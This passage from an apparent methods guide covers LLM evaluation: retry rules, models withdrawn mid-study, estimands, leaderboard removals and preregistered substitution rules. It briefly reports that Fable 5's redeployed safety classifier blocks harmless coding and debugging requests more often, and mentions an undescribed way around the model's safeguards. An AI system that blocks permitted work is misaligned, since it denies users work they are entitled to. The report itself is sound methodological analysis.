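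| Treatment of missing responses | Failure rate, normal | Failure rate, forced handover | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Weighted by inverse probability | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Counted as failures | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Allowed to be missing not at random, to a moderate degree | – | – | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The last column is probably an average of each model's reduction, so it differs a little from the reduction calculated from the failure rates alone.

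Counting blanks as failures shrinks the effect even if both conditions have equally many. If 20% of responses are missing in each, the normal failure rate rises by 7 points, from 64.5% to 71.6%, while the rate with forced handover rises by 16, from 18.9% to 35.1%, because many more of its blanks would have been successes. This rule is probably too harsh here, because Wang wanted to count confident wrong answers, and someone who gets no reply because of a network error hasn't received one.

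Weighting barely changed the result, but this is weak reassurance because weighting can correct only for features that Wang recorded. The range in the last row is more informative. Forced handover reduced failures under every assumption Wang tried, though the reduction could be small. The amount of missing data is unclear because, according to the dataset's documentation, only 3–4% of records for the models Wang kept had failed calls. Some of the difference may come from two models Wang excluded, one that its provider removed partway through and one for which every call failed.

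### Rules for repeating runs

Retrying a transport failure does no harm if the failure was unrelated to the answer. But retrying refusals or unreadable replies gives a model extra chances on the items it handles badly.

Suppose that on each attempt a model gives a correct, readable answer with probability c and an unusable reply with probability u. If the researcher retries only unusable replies, up to k times, and the attempts are independent, the expected score is:

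c × (1 − uᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − u)

Suppose a model answers correctly on 30% of attempts (c), gives an unreadable response on 60% (u) and gives a readable wrong answer on the other 10%. If the researcher retries only unreadable responses, the model scores 30% with no retries, 48% with one and 59% with two. With unlimited retries, its score approaches c/(1 − u), or 75%. A rival that always gives a readable answer and is right half the time scores 50% however many retries are allowed. The rival therefore scores higher if the researcher allows at most one retry, and lower with two or more.

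The limit of 75% is the model's accuracy among its usable replies. Unlimited retries therefore inflate a score just as leaving out the failures does, but they are harder to spot because the final results file has no blanks, and only a log of every attempt would reveal them.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* allowed retries only for transport failures. A failed request could be resent once, with exactly the same input, and resends could not exceed 5% of the planned requests. If the second attempt also failed, it counted as a failed answer. The study never retried refusals, truncated replies or unreadable output, and scored them as if the model had repeated the starting probability given in the prompt. That is a sensible penalty when measuring how well models use evidence, because it gives the model no credit for using any.

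They also checked whether some versions of the prompt failed more often than others, which could create a false difference between versions. They would compare two versions only if their failure rates differed by no more than one percentage point, and the largest difference was 0.27 points. In the end, only 11 of the 57,600 responses from the four commercial models failed. Leaving out the seven puzzles with a missing answer in the main comparisons moved one registered estimate from 0.259 to 0.258 and did not change the conclusions.

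Retry rules matter more for AI agents because their runs are long and it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the test software failed. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that booked clinic appointments or approved insurance claims while the underlying records changed. The researchers decided whether each run was valid before judging whether the agent had succeeded. They could replace a run only if the provider had rejected the request or the agent had not received its intended input. Their registered reserve allowed up to two replacements per planned run and six per block of runs.

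Kadu and colleagues counted an agent as failed if it used up its actions, 48 for the clinic task and 40 for the claims task, and did not give it another run. This is fair as long as every agent has the same limit and a competent agent can finish within it. They checked beforehand that a scripted program could complete each task. Without the rule, a slow agent would get a second try, while an agent that finished quickly but made a mistake would not.

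The rules for the tasks differed only in how they treated runs in which the software never changed the record. The software made this change only after the agent had viewed the record and moved on to the booking or claim form. A run without the change counted as a failure in the claims task, but in the clinic task the researchers replaced it because the agent had not faced the situation they wanted to test. Both rules are defensible, although replacement will overstate the performance of an agent that often gets lost before it reaches the form.

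The researchers also set a cutoff date for completing the runs. By then, only 21 of the 51 planned clinic runs with Claude Sonnet 5 had counted, so they drew no conclusion about that model.

Deciding on validity before looking at the score also prevents the bias that comes from rerunning only wrong answers. Suppose A gets 240 of 400 items right, and the researcher suspects that a technical fault caused 40 of its 160 wrong answers. The researcher reruns those 40, and 13 come out right. A's score rises from 60.0% to 63.3%, even if there was no fault. Rerunning B's suspected failures too would be fairer, but both scores would still be too high, because correct answers would not be checked for faults.

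The sample preregistration for Models A to F allowed up to two retries for any reply without a clear answer before counting it as wrong. A better entry would allow retries only for transport failures, cap their total number, and require the researcher to log every attempt. It would count refusals and unreadable replies as wrong the first time, and require the researcher to report each model's score with and without those replies.

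## Models that become unavailable during a study

A retry can recover a lost answer only while the provider still offers the model. Providers announce most withdrawals in advance, so a researcher can avoid many losses by checking the dates. For the remaining losses, the plan needs a rule for handling a partly tested model.

### Why models disappear

Most models become unavailable through scheduled retirement. Companies have limited computing capacity, and according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle* set out how much notice customers get. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock.

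| Provider | Minimum notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Applies only to platforms that Anthropic runs |
| AWS (Bedrock) | 6 months for most models, 45 days for some | New customers lose access when the notice period starts |

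In an older version of its *Model Deprecations* page, whose latest entry dates from September 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for all but its earliest models. Its recent announcements have stayed close to the new, shorter minimum, with 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60 for Claude Opus 4.5.

On Bedrock, existing customers may lose access to a model before it retires if they go 15 days without using it during the notice period. A researcher who spends three weeks analysing data before returning for a second round of collection could find the model unavailable months before its official retirement date.

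The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled Claude Opus 4 for removal from the company's data platform on 1 May 2026, 45 days before Anthropic retired it. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models were scheduled for removal on the same day, although anyone with the files could still run them elsewhere. A preregistration should therefore name the platform as well as the snapshot, and the researcher should check that platform's schedule.

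Business disputes can also end access. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*, reported that OpenAI had cut off Cursor, a programming tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had recently bought. OpenAI said it had no confidence that SpaceX would keep to the service agreements. Anyone testing OpenAI's models through Cursor would have needed another route to them, and because Cursor adds its own software around a model, results from the two routes might not have been comparable.

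A model can remain available but become impossible to test as planned. A price rise may exhaust the budget, or the provider may stop offering the model in the researcher's region or remove a setting. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. Earlier versions also return an error for Anthropic's newer models if the temperature isn't the default. A researcher who had registered a temperature of 0 for one of these models, as in the sample preregistration for Models A to F, could not have followed the plan.

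Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and AWS doesn't move customers to a replacement automatically, so the error alerts researchers to the problem. They get no error when an alias starts pointing to a different model.

After a company retires a model, researchers have few ways to regain access to it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make old models public again but has not promised to, and it admits that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS mentions private arrangements with providers. These options might suit a large company, but few academic researchers could count on them.

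### How long models last

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, rechecked Siddiqui's previously published census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months and the mean was 18.72. The times ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years.

These figures are approximate. The census does not cover every retirement, and its release dates may not match when a model first became available on each platform. Retirement dates can also differ by platform: Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own platforms on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud kept it longer. Some of the retirements were still only planned when Ku and Siddiqui wrote, and Google had already moved the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16 October to 20 October 2026. A census of retired models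 also leaves out those still running, some of which will last much longer, so the true median may be higher.

Anthropic's recent models have nevertheless lasted less time than the census median. Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, Sonnet 4 lasted 13 and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14, counting from the dates in their snapshot names.

The census gives a rough idea of how often a study will lose a model. If every model lasted 16.45 months and a researcher chose one at a random point in its life, the chance of losing it during a three-month study would be 3/16.45, or 18%. With six models whose retirement dates were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.82⁶, or about 70%. For a one-week study, the chance falls to 1.4% for one model and 8% for six.

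Researchers can usually reduce the risk of losing a model during a study by choosing newer models. Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, typically a year after release. Finishing data collection quickly is safest, since even a model with a distant retirement date can suddenly become unavailable.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release on 9 June 2026. The US government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards and ordered Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone. Its other models were unaffected.

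When Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, Anthropic had added a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks some of them (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the previous safeguards did. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

A researcher who tested Fable 5 on half the items before the suspension and the other half afterwards would therefore have results from two systems under one name. Some of the later answers might come from Opus 4.8, which could make a noticeable difference if most of the items were coding tasks. The researcher should log every notice of a blocked request to be able to separate those answers, and could repeat some of the earlier items to see whether the scores had changed.

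The plan should also state how long the researcher will wait for an unavailable model. Fable 5's suspension lasted 19 days, so a researcher with a two-week limit would have counted the model as lost, while one with a three-week limit would have resumed the study.

### Estimands for interrupted treatment

Medical researchers have a detailed framework for deciding what to count when something interrupts a trial. The International Council for Harmonisation published it in 2019 as E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guideline E9. Before choosing a method of analysis, investigators define their estimand by specifying the treatments, the patients, the outcome measure, the summary figure for comparing groups, and how they will handle intercurrent events.

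An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment begins and affects what the outcome means or whether it exists. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, switch to another one or die. E9(R1) separates these events from missing data. If a patient stops the drug and then misses an appointment, the investigators have to decide whether the outcome after stopping matters to their question. The missed measurement is a missing-data problem only if that outcome matters.

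In an evaluation study, the treatment is a model with its settings, the test items take the place of patients, and the model's shutdown is an intercurrent event. E9(R1) describes five strategies for such events, and each has a rough equivalent for a withdrawn model.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | For a withdrawn model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final outcome even if the patient stopped the drug | Keep sending items to the same product and score whatever comes back | What would someone who kept using this product get? |
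| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the patient had not stopped | Estimate the model's score on the full set of items | How well would this model have done on the whole test? |
| Composite variable | Count stopping as a treatment failure | Count every unanswered item as wrong | How much of this work would the service have done in the time? |
| While on treatment | Use outcomes only up to the point of stopping | Score only the items the model answered | How well did the model do before it disappeared? |
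| Principal stratum | Compare only patients who would have stayed on either drug | Compare two models only on items that both answered | Which model is better on the shared items? |

The treatment policy strategy doesn't work for a snapshot that has shut down, because the snapshot can't answer later items. E9(R1) rules the strategy out for deaths for the same reason, since no later outcome exists. If a product continues under the same name, the strategy can still be used. For Fable 5, it would mean scoring every answer users received, including those from Opus 4.8, which is sensible in a study of the product but wrong in a study of the underlying model.

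Counting unanswered items as wrong makes the score depend on when the study began. The same model might have answered everything if the study had started a week earlier. The penalty is reasonable if a buyer wants to know how reliable a supplier was over a certain period, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how good the model is.

The principal stratum strategy is easier to use with AI models than with patients. Each patient normally gets only one of the drugs, so investigators have to rely on assumptions about who would have stayed on both. In an evaluation, both models can be given the same items, and the results file shows which items both answered.

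The right strategy also depends on whether the study is about particular models, a class of models or a ranking. If a study asks whether Model A beats Model B and B becomes unavailable, the researcher has only a partial comparison. Running another model in B's place can't complete it, because that would change the research question.

If a study tests a claim about a class of models, such as that open-weight models share a certain bias, each model is only an example of the class. The researcher can report the result with and without the model that has incomplete data, or use a substitute under a rule written beforehand. But losses within a class are rarely random. Providers tend to retire older models, so dropping every retired model will gradually skew the sample toward newer ones.

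In a ranking, the researcher can leave a model with incomplete results unranked or give the range of places it might have had. Removing it altogether would move every model below it up one place, which readers might mistake for an improvement.

### A model that stops after 250 items

Suppose that in the invented study, Models A to E finish all 400 items, but the provider withdraws Model F after 250. A scores 78%, B 77%, C 70%, D 66% and E 55%. F answers 150 of its 250 items correctly, a score of 60%.

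The worst-case bounds used earlier for missing answers put F's score on the full set between 37.5% (150/400) and 75% (300/400). F could have finished anywhere from third, behind A and B, to sixth.

Now suppose the items ran in the order of the original file, with easier ones first. E got 150 of the first 250 items right and 70 of the last 150, for a total of 220, or 55%. E and F are level at 60% on the 250 items they both answered, and E's overall score is lower only because it includes the harder items. The comparison is valid only for the shared items, because the existing answers don't show whether F would have done better or worse than E on the harder ones.

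If the researcher had put the items in random order, F's 60% would be an unbiased estimate of its full score, provided the shutdown had nothing to do with the items themselves. For a random sample of n items from a fixed set of N, the standard error is approximately:

√[(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n]

With n = 250, N = 400 and p = 0.6, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for F's score on the 400 items would be about 56% to 64%, much narrower than the range of 37.5% to 75%. If E still scored 55% and D 66%, F would probably have come fifth. The formula includes the factor 1 − n/N because only the results on the 150 missing items are uncertain. For a wider question, such as how F would do on general-knowledge questions of this kind, the standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 2.4 if F had finished.

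Random order gives less protection when the items themselves cause the model to become unavailable. Suppose a provider closes the researcher's account after a certain number of questions about hacking. The point at which F becomes unavailable then depends on the items it has already received, so those items are no longer a simple random sample.

All the models should get the items in the same random order, in case more than one becomes unavailable. If two models each stop after 250 of 400 items, they will have answered the same 250. With a separate random order for each model, they would share only about 156 items (250 × 250/400).

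Alternating between models also helps. Suppose a researcher tests six models on 400 items, one model per day, with F last. If F's provider shuts it down halfway through the fifth day, the researcher has no data on F. The researcher could instead split the items into eight random blocks of 50 and run all six models on each block before starting the next. Testing would still take six days in total, but F would have completed six blocks, or 300 items, before the shutdown.

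Blocks also spread each model's runs over the same period, so if a provider makes some other change on the fourth day, a comparison within each block can reveal it. The researcher can also balance the blocks by subject, so that a partial score covers roughly the same mix of questions as the full one. Using blocks takes hardly any extra work and is probably the best protection available.

### A judge lost between two collections

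In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one model became unavailable partway through the study, and the researcher followed a preregistered rule. The study tested 12 language models, all run on Bedrock, as essay markers. They marked 977 Portuguese essays and were then due to mark 1,400 English ones, each at least three times.

The researcher knew that some model names were aliases and feared that a provider might change a model without notice. As a check, every judge marked the same 12 essays at temperature 0. These "identity canaries" ran at the start of data collection, at the boundary between two days and at the end. A shift in a judge's marks would have suggested that the model behind the name had changed.

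Between the Portuguese and English collections, Claude Sonnet 4 moved to "legacy" status and became unavailable to the study, and all 12 canaries (test requests) failed. According to the paper, any request would have revealed this refusal. The canaries were more useful for the data already collected, because Sonnet 4 had passed the earlier checks, which gave the researcher some evidence that the same model had marked all the Portuguese essays.

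AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, contains the same 15-day inactivity rule as the newer policy. That rule could explain the loss of access to Sonnet 4 if the model had been idle for long enough, though the cause is uncertain. Sending a test request every week or so would protect a study against that rule and reveal other losses sooner.

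The researcher kept Sonnet 4's Portuguese marks, which were complete. One English mark arrived 95 seconds after the first refusal, evidently because the restriction had not yet reached every server. The researcher excluded that mark and ran the English analysis with 11 judges.

The study compared successive versions of several models to see whether an upgrade changed how harshly they marked. The plan ruled out a substitute for Sonnet 4 because Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were one of the registered pairs, and a different model would not have tested that upgrade. The researcher could still compare the pair in Portuguese but could not check the result in English.

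This rule was right for comparing versions, but stricter than necessary for the study's other main question, how much judges differ from one another, because there Sonnet 4 was just one example of a judge. Losing it probably had little effect on that result. For normally distributed marks, the average gap between the harshest and most lenient judges is only about 3% smaller with 11 judges than with 12. A plan could list the two analyses separately and allow a substitute only in the one that measures differences between judges.

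### Removals from Chatbot Arena

Leaderboard owners can also remove models, and on Chatbot Arena this can affect the scores of those that remain. Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models and found that the Arena had "silently deprecated" 205 of them, meaning that it had stopped or almost stopped showing them to visitors without telling the companies that made them. The site's public code listed only 47 models as deprecated. At least nine models must be in both groups, since 205 and 47 add up to 252, nine more than the number examined.

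They also found that open models were more likely to be removed. The Arena had removed 89% of fully open-source models and 87.8% of open-weight ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. This means 20% of proprietary models remained but only about 12% of open ones, a substantial difference for a company that wants its model to keep collecting votes, though the paper's phrase "far more likely" is an exaggeration.

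Some removals are unavoidable, for example when a provider stops offering a model. The Arena's policy also allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues object that "and/or" makes the rule impossible to audit, that "same series" has no definition, and that prices change. They also say that some of the removed models did not meet the stated criteria. They propose retiring the bottom 30% of models in each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source) once the scores have settled.

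Removals can matter because the Arena uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If one model is twice as strong as a second, it should win two-thirds of their contests. If the second is twice as strong as a third, the first should beat the third four times out of five, even if the two have never been compared directly. The Arena can therefore rank models that were never available at the same time, as long as visitors ask similar kinds of questions throughout and enough contests link the models.

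Singh and colleagues simulated how removing a model affects a ranking when the mix of tasks changes, using four models and two types of task. One model had a 90% chance of beating a rival on the first type but only a 20% chance on the second. The simulation ran 2,000 contests, which were mostly of the first type at the beginning and shifted towards the second. When the researchers removed the rival halfway through, the final order of the four models changed, and the rival ranked lower than it did when it stayed.

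A simpler version with only those two models shows why. With equal numbers of each type of contest, the first model would win 55% overall and lead by about 35 points on the Arena's scale. If the rival becomes unavailable before it is tested on the newer kind of question, the first model's win rate stays at 90% and its lead is about 380 points.

This example is extreme, because few models would go from losing 90% of contests to winning 80% when the subject changes. The correct ranking also isn't obvious. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking without removals as the true order, but that ranking depends on how many questions of each type visitors happened to ask. Someone choosing a model for programming would want a ranking based on programming questions, regardless of which models had been retired.

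The other danger is too few contests between groups of models. If two groups never meet, or one group wins every contest between them, the method cannot give a unique, finite set of scores. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 contests among seven models of known strength. The method recovered the correct order when every model could meet every other, but ranked the four weakest models incorrectly when each model could meet only a few others.

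Errors also add up along a chain of comparisons. If two evenly matched models are compared 100 times, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 35 points. If they are connected only by a chain of four such pairings, the standard error doubles to about 70 points. Removing a model can lengthen these chains, because new models can no longer be compared with it.

The simulations show that removals can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking, but not how much they distorted the Arena's ranking. Singh and colleagues lacked the site's complete raw data and present a disconnected network only as a possibility. In its reply, LMArena disputed several of their other figures but did not challenge the count of 205. It promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones on the leaderboard. Marking them would let readers see which scores are out of date, but it would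 not restore the missing contests.

When a study gives every model the same fixed items and scores each answer separately, losing one model does not change the others' scores. In the invented study, F's disappearance cannot change A's 78%. If the judge instead picked the better of two answers and the researcher turned its choices into Bradley–Terry scores, losing F could shift the scores of the other five. The researcher could reduce this effect by comparing all the remaining models with one another on every item, so that none of their scores depended on comparisons with F.

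## Replacing a lost model

When a provider withdraws a model, it usually recommends a successor, and a researcher can start running the remaining items on that successor within minutes. Large school surveys have replaced missing participants for decades, and their rules are a good guide to which problems a replacement can and cannot fix.

### Replacement schools

In the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), each country tests 15-year-olds at a random sample of schools, usually at least 150. Some of those schools decline to take part. According to *The PISA target population, the PISA samples, and the definition of schools*, the people who draw the sample also name two replacements for each school when they draw it. They choose the two schools most similar to it by the statistical criteria they used for sampling.

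TIMSS, a similar study of mathematics and science, tests pupils in the fourth and eighth years of school. Siegel and Foy (2024), in *TIMSS Sample Design*, describe how it picks replacement schools. The survey team sorts the list of schools by size and by characteristics such as region, so that neighbours on the list resemble each other. The replacements are usually the schools just before and after the sampled one. A country may use them only after every attempt to persuade the original school has failed. It may not replace a class that refuses, presumably because a school could then offer a better one.

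These rules limit what officials can do to improve their results. Without them, officials might replace a school that refused with one that has high marks, or give up on a reluctant school because an easier one was nearby. PISA also has an outside contractor draw the samples. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), only Japan drew its own sample in 2022, for confidentiality reasons, and the contractor checked the draw by repeating it with the same random numbers.

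PISA limits how far replacement schools can compensate for missing ones. At least 85% of the original schools should take part. If 65% to 85% do, replacements can make up the shortfall, but the lower the original rate, the higher the final rate has to be. Below 65%, replacements can't bring the sample up to the standard. In 2022, replacements raised school participation from 66% to 90% in the Netherlands, which still missed its target, and from 51% to 63% in the United States. Countries that miss the standard have to investigate whether the missing schools or pupils bias their results.

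Both surveys publish response rates before and after replacement. For the fourth year of school in TIMSS 2023, IEA's *Participation Rates (Weighted)* (2024) lists the Netherlands at 54% before replacement and 81% after, and the United States at 63% and 82%. It marks both countries as meeting the guidelines only with replacements. The Dutch rates differ by 27 points, so about a third of the Dutch participation came from replacement schools.

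Replacement restores the sample size but does not remove the bias from non-response, because every replacement is a school that agreed to take part. If a share r of schools refuse, and willing and refusing schools would average W and R, then:

bias without replacement = r × (W − R)

Suppose 30% of schools refuse, willing schools average 500 points, and refusing schools would have averaged 480. The true average is 494, so the willing schools' average is six points too high. Replacing the refusing schools with other willing schools raises participation to 100% but leaves the average at 500. Matching the replacements to the refusing schools helps only as far as the matched characteristics explain the 20-point gap. If size and region explain half of it, the replacements will average 490 and the bias will fall to three points.

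Replacement schools raised England's response rate for PISA 2025 from 78% to 90%. The UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England* says that the participating schools were highly representative of the country. But the pupils in those schools who missed the test were slightly more likely to have been eligible for free school meals or to receive support for special educational needs, and replacing schools can't correct for their absence. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports the OECD's warning that incomplete responses from US schools might have biased the country's scores in either direction.

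Some early-phase drug trials replace patients who drop out. To find a safe dose, investigators may give three patients a low dose, watch them for a few weeks, and try a higher dose on the next three if nobody has a serious side effect. A patient who moves away after a week hasn't shown whether the dose is safe, so the investigators recruit another. A patient who leaves because of a serious side effect stays in the count, since replacing that patient would hide evidence that the dose is unsafe. The rule secures enough complete observations, but it depends on investigators correctly judging why each patient left. A patient who drops out because of tiredness, for example, may have had an unrecognised side effect.

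Replacement is riskier in a study of AI models than in a school survey, where the original draw could easily have picked the replacement school. Companies release successor models to improve on old ones, so replacing retired models with them will usually raise the scores.

### One score from two models

In the invented study, Model F answered 150 of 250 items correctly (60%) before its provider withdrew it. Suppose the researcher gives the remaining 150 items to its successor, F2, which gets 120 right (80%). Their combined score would be 270 out of 400, or 67.5%, which would rank fourth, between C at 70% and D at 66%. That score is too high for F and too low for F2. If the items were in random order, F would probably have come fifth on all 400 items, and F2 might have come first.

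The pooled score also depends on the date of the shutdown. If the two models' accuracies are 60% and 80% throughout, and F answers n items, then:

pooled score = [n × 60% + (400 − n) × 80%] / 400

A shutdown after 100 items would give 75%, and one after 350 would give 62.5%, although neither model had changed.

The researcher could instead run F2 on the 250 items F had answered. If F2 gets 196 right, its total is 316, or 79%. This gives F2 a complete score to compare with A's 78%, and F2 beats F by 196 to 150 on the 250 items both answered. This option takes only 250 extra runs and is usually the best choice, provided the results list F2 under its own name. It still doesn't show how F would have done on the last 150 items.

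Reporting the two partial scores separately needs no extra runs, but F and F2 would then have no items in common. Even with the items in random order, the 20-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. If the easier items came first, F2 got the harder ones, and the gap would understate F2's advantage.

The researcher can also leave F unreplaced and report its partial score with an interval, which is the right choice if the study was specifically about F.

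### How closely successors match

Pooling would do little harm if successors behaved just like the models they replaced. Ku and Siddiqui, who rechecked the census of retired models, also examined what happens when a user follows a provider's advice to switch. Siddiqui had earlier asked four open-weight models, all hosted by the company Groq, to approve or decline the same 50 cases. Groq recommends two of these models as replacements for the other two.

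| Recommended switch | Approvals before | Approvals after | Decisions reversed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-OSS 120B | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 19 (38%) | 26% to 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B | 49 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 32 (64%) | 50% to 76% |

Chance variation between runs explains very little of this. Each model judged every case three times at a temperature of zero, and only 4 of the 600 replies differed from that model's usual decision on the case.

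Ku and Siddiqui acknowledge that both figures have serious limits. They chose these model pairings only after collecting the answers. The Llama models were limited to 120 tokens per reply and had no reasoning setting, while the GPT-OSS models had 900 tokens and low reasoning effort, so the settings may have caused some of the reversals. The 64% is the weaker figure because Llama 3.1 8B approved all but one of the cases and so hardly distinguished between them. Any successor that approved only 17 cases would have reversed at least 32 decisions.

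Similarly, most of the 38% follows from the fall in approvals. Going from 23 to 6 requires at least 17 reversals, and there were 19. GPT-OSS 120B seems to have been much stricter than Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama had approved five of the six cases that GPT-OSS approved, so the two may have agreed fairly well about which cases were strongest. A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, since the new decision may be better, but a stricter successor is still a serious problem for anyone pooling approval rates.

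Cacioli (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Beyond the Mean*, preregistering the main predictions and using the same settings for every model. Four small models each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. But Cacioli counted a reliable change on 21% of questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen, with almost as many declines as improvements. Declines outnumbered improvements for Llama in physics and for Qwen in law.

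Cacioli's test for "reliable" change is lenient. It comes from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. By the paper's formula, a change of two correct answers in ten is enough. But if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time, even if nothing has changed. The paper also gives two conflicting counts of the changed Llama questions, 426 and 591. With the lower count and a stricter standard of at least four answers in ten, about 15% of questions changed for Llama and 24% for Qwen. These models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the largest current models.

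How much it matters that a model was replaced partway through a study depends on what the study reports. If Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 for the last 150 of 400 items, the average score would rise by only about 0.6 points. But a comparison of subjects, or a list of the questions the model gets wrong, could be badly misleading.

### Two studies that changed their models

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether language models shift their political stance to match the user's wording or stated views. They had registered six models, and their appendix maps each one to what they actually ran:

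| Registered | Collected |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout |
| Falcon 3 | Falcon 3 10B |
| DeepSeek Qwen | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B |
| Command R+ | Command A |
| Mistral | Mistral Large |
| Not registered | Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

Every study that changes its models should publish a table like this. It would be more useful with two further columns, one for the date of each change and one for the results the team had seen by then.

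The reasons for the changes are less convincing. The registration mentioned "the inclusion of additional models if relevant ones are released". The paper describes this as anticipating substitutions, but the wording only covers adding models, not replacing them. The paper also says that newer releases had superseded Command R+ and the original Mistral. This is a weaker reason than losing access to them, and because both were open-weight models, the team could presumably still have run them. The registered names were also vague, since "Mistral" could refer to many different models.

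Because the team ran two generations of Gemma and Llama, the study also shows how much such a choice can matter. When prompts included a short biography of the user, the user's stated ideology explained 23% of the variation in Gemma 2's answers that remained after allowing for other factors, and 37% for Gemma 3. The figures were 6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 22% for Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model. Ideology mattered more than race, gender, age or education in all four models, but the size of its effect differed greatly between generations.

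Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the two older models out of the main analysis so that the Gemma and Llama families would not count twice. They also reported the three closed models separately. Replacing a loaded phrase such as "undocumented migrants" with its rival, "illegal immigrants", changed which side a model supported in 16.9% of cases for the seven main open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. The separation mattered because an average over all ten would have been about 13% and would have depended on how many closed models the team added.

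Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used answers from ten models to study how consistently judges mark. When the cloud platform retired some earlier versions during the study, Ayyagari replaced them with their "nearest served successors". This matters less than it would in a ranking, because the answers are only material for the judges. But a successor that closely matches another model in the study would make the judges look less reliable, because judges are most inconsistent when two answers are about equally good. "Nearest" could refer to release date, size, price or ability, and each might lead to a different model.

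### A substitution rule

A researcher can settle most of these questions in the preregistration. In the invented study, the rule for Model F might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider announces that F will close before the study ends, or F returns no answers for 14 days |
| First step | Look for the same snapshot on another platform |
| Substitutes | F2, then F3, both dated snapshots; skip any model already in the study |
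| Decision | A colleague who has seen no scores applies the list and records the date |
| Overlap | While F is still available, F and F2 each answer the same 50 items five times |
| Rerun | The substitute answers all 400 items with F's prompt and settings |
| Limit | No more than two substitutions among the six models |
| Reporting | F's partial score, the substitute's full score, and any result for the whole group with and without the substitute |

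A new release or a disappointing score must not count as a reason to replace a model, because the researcher could then keep replacing models until the results looked right. Searching other platforms first is the equivalent of persuading a reluctant school to take part, and it may work because platforms often retire the same model on different dates. If the researcher finds F elsewhere, they should rerun some of its earlier items there, in case the new platform runs the model differently.

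The substitutes have to be listed before F disappears, because by then the researcher may know a great deal about the candidates. Someone who hopes to show that small models are unreliable could pick a successor with poor published scores. Two named substitutes, as in PISA, will usually be enough for a short study. For a long study, the best substitute may not exist yet, so the plan can instead give a criterion that an outsider could apply, as in the protocol for registering a test on the next model released.

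"The provider's recommended successor" can be an ambiguous criterion for choosing a replacement. Groq offered users of Llama 3.3 70B both a Qwen model and GPT-OSS 120B. In his original report, Siddiqui compared the smaller and larger models within each family and called them predecessors and successors, a label he later corrected. A recommended successor may also already be in the study, as both GPT-OSS models were in Siddiqui's test, so using it as the replacement would count one model twice.

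PISA's contractor has no stake in a country's score. A small research team probably can't hire an outsider, but a colleague who hasn't seen any results, or a short script that doesn't use them, can apply the list. If the only person available has seen scores, the team should record which ones.

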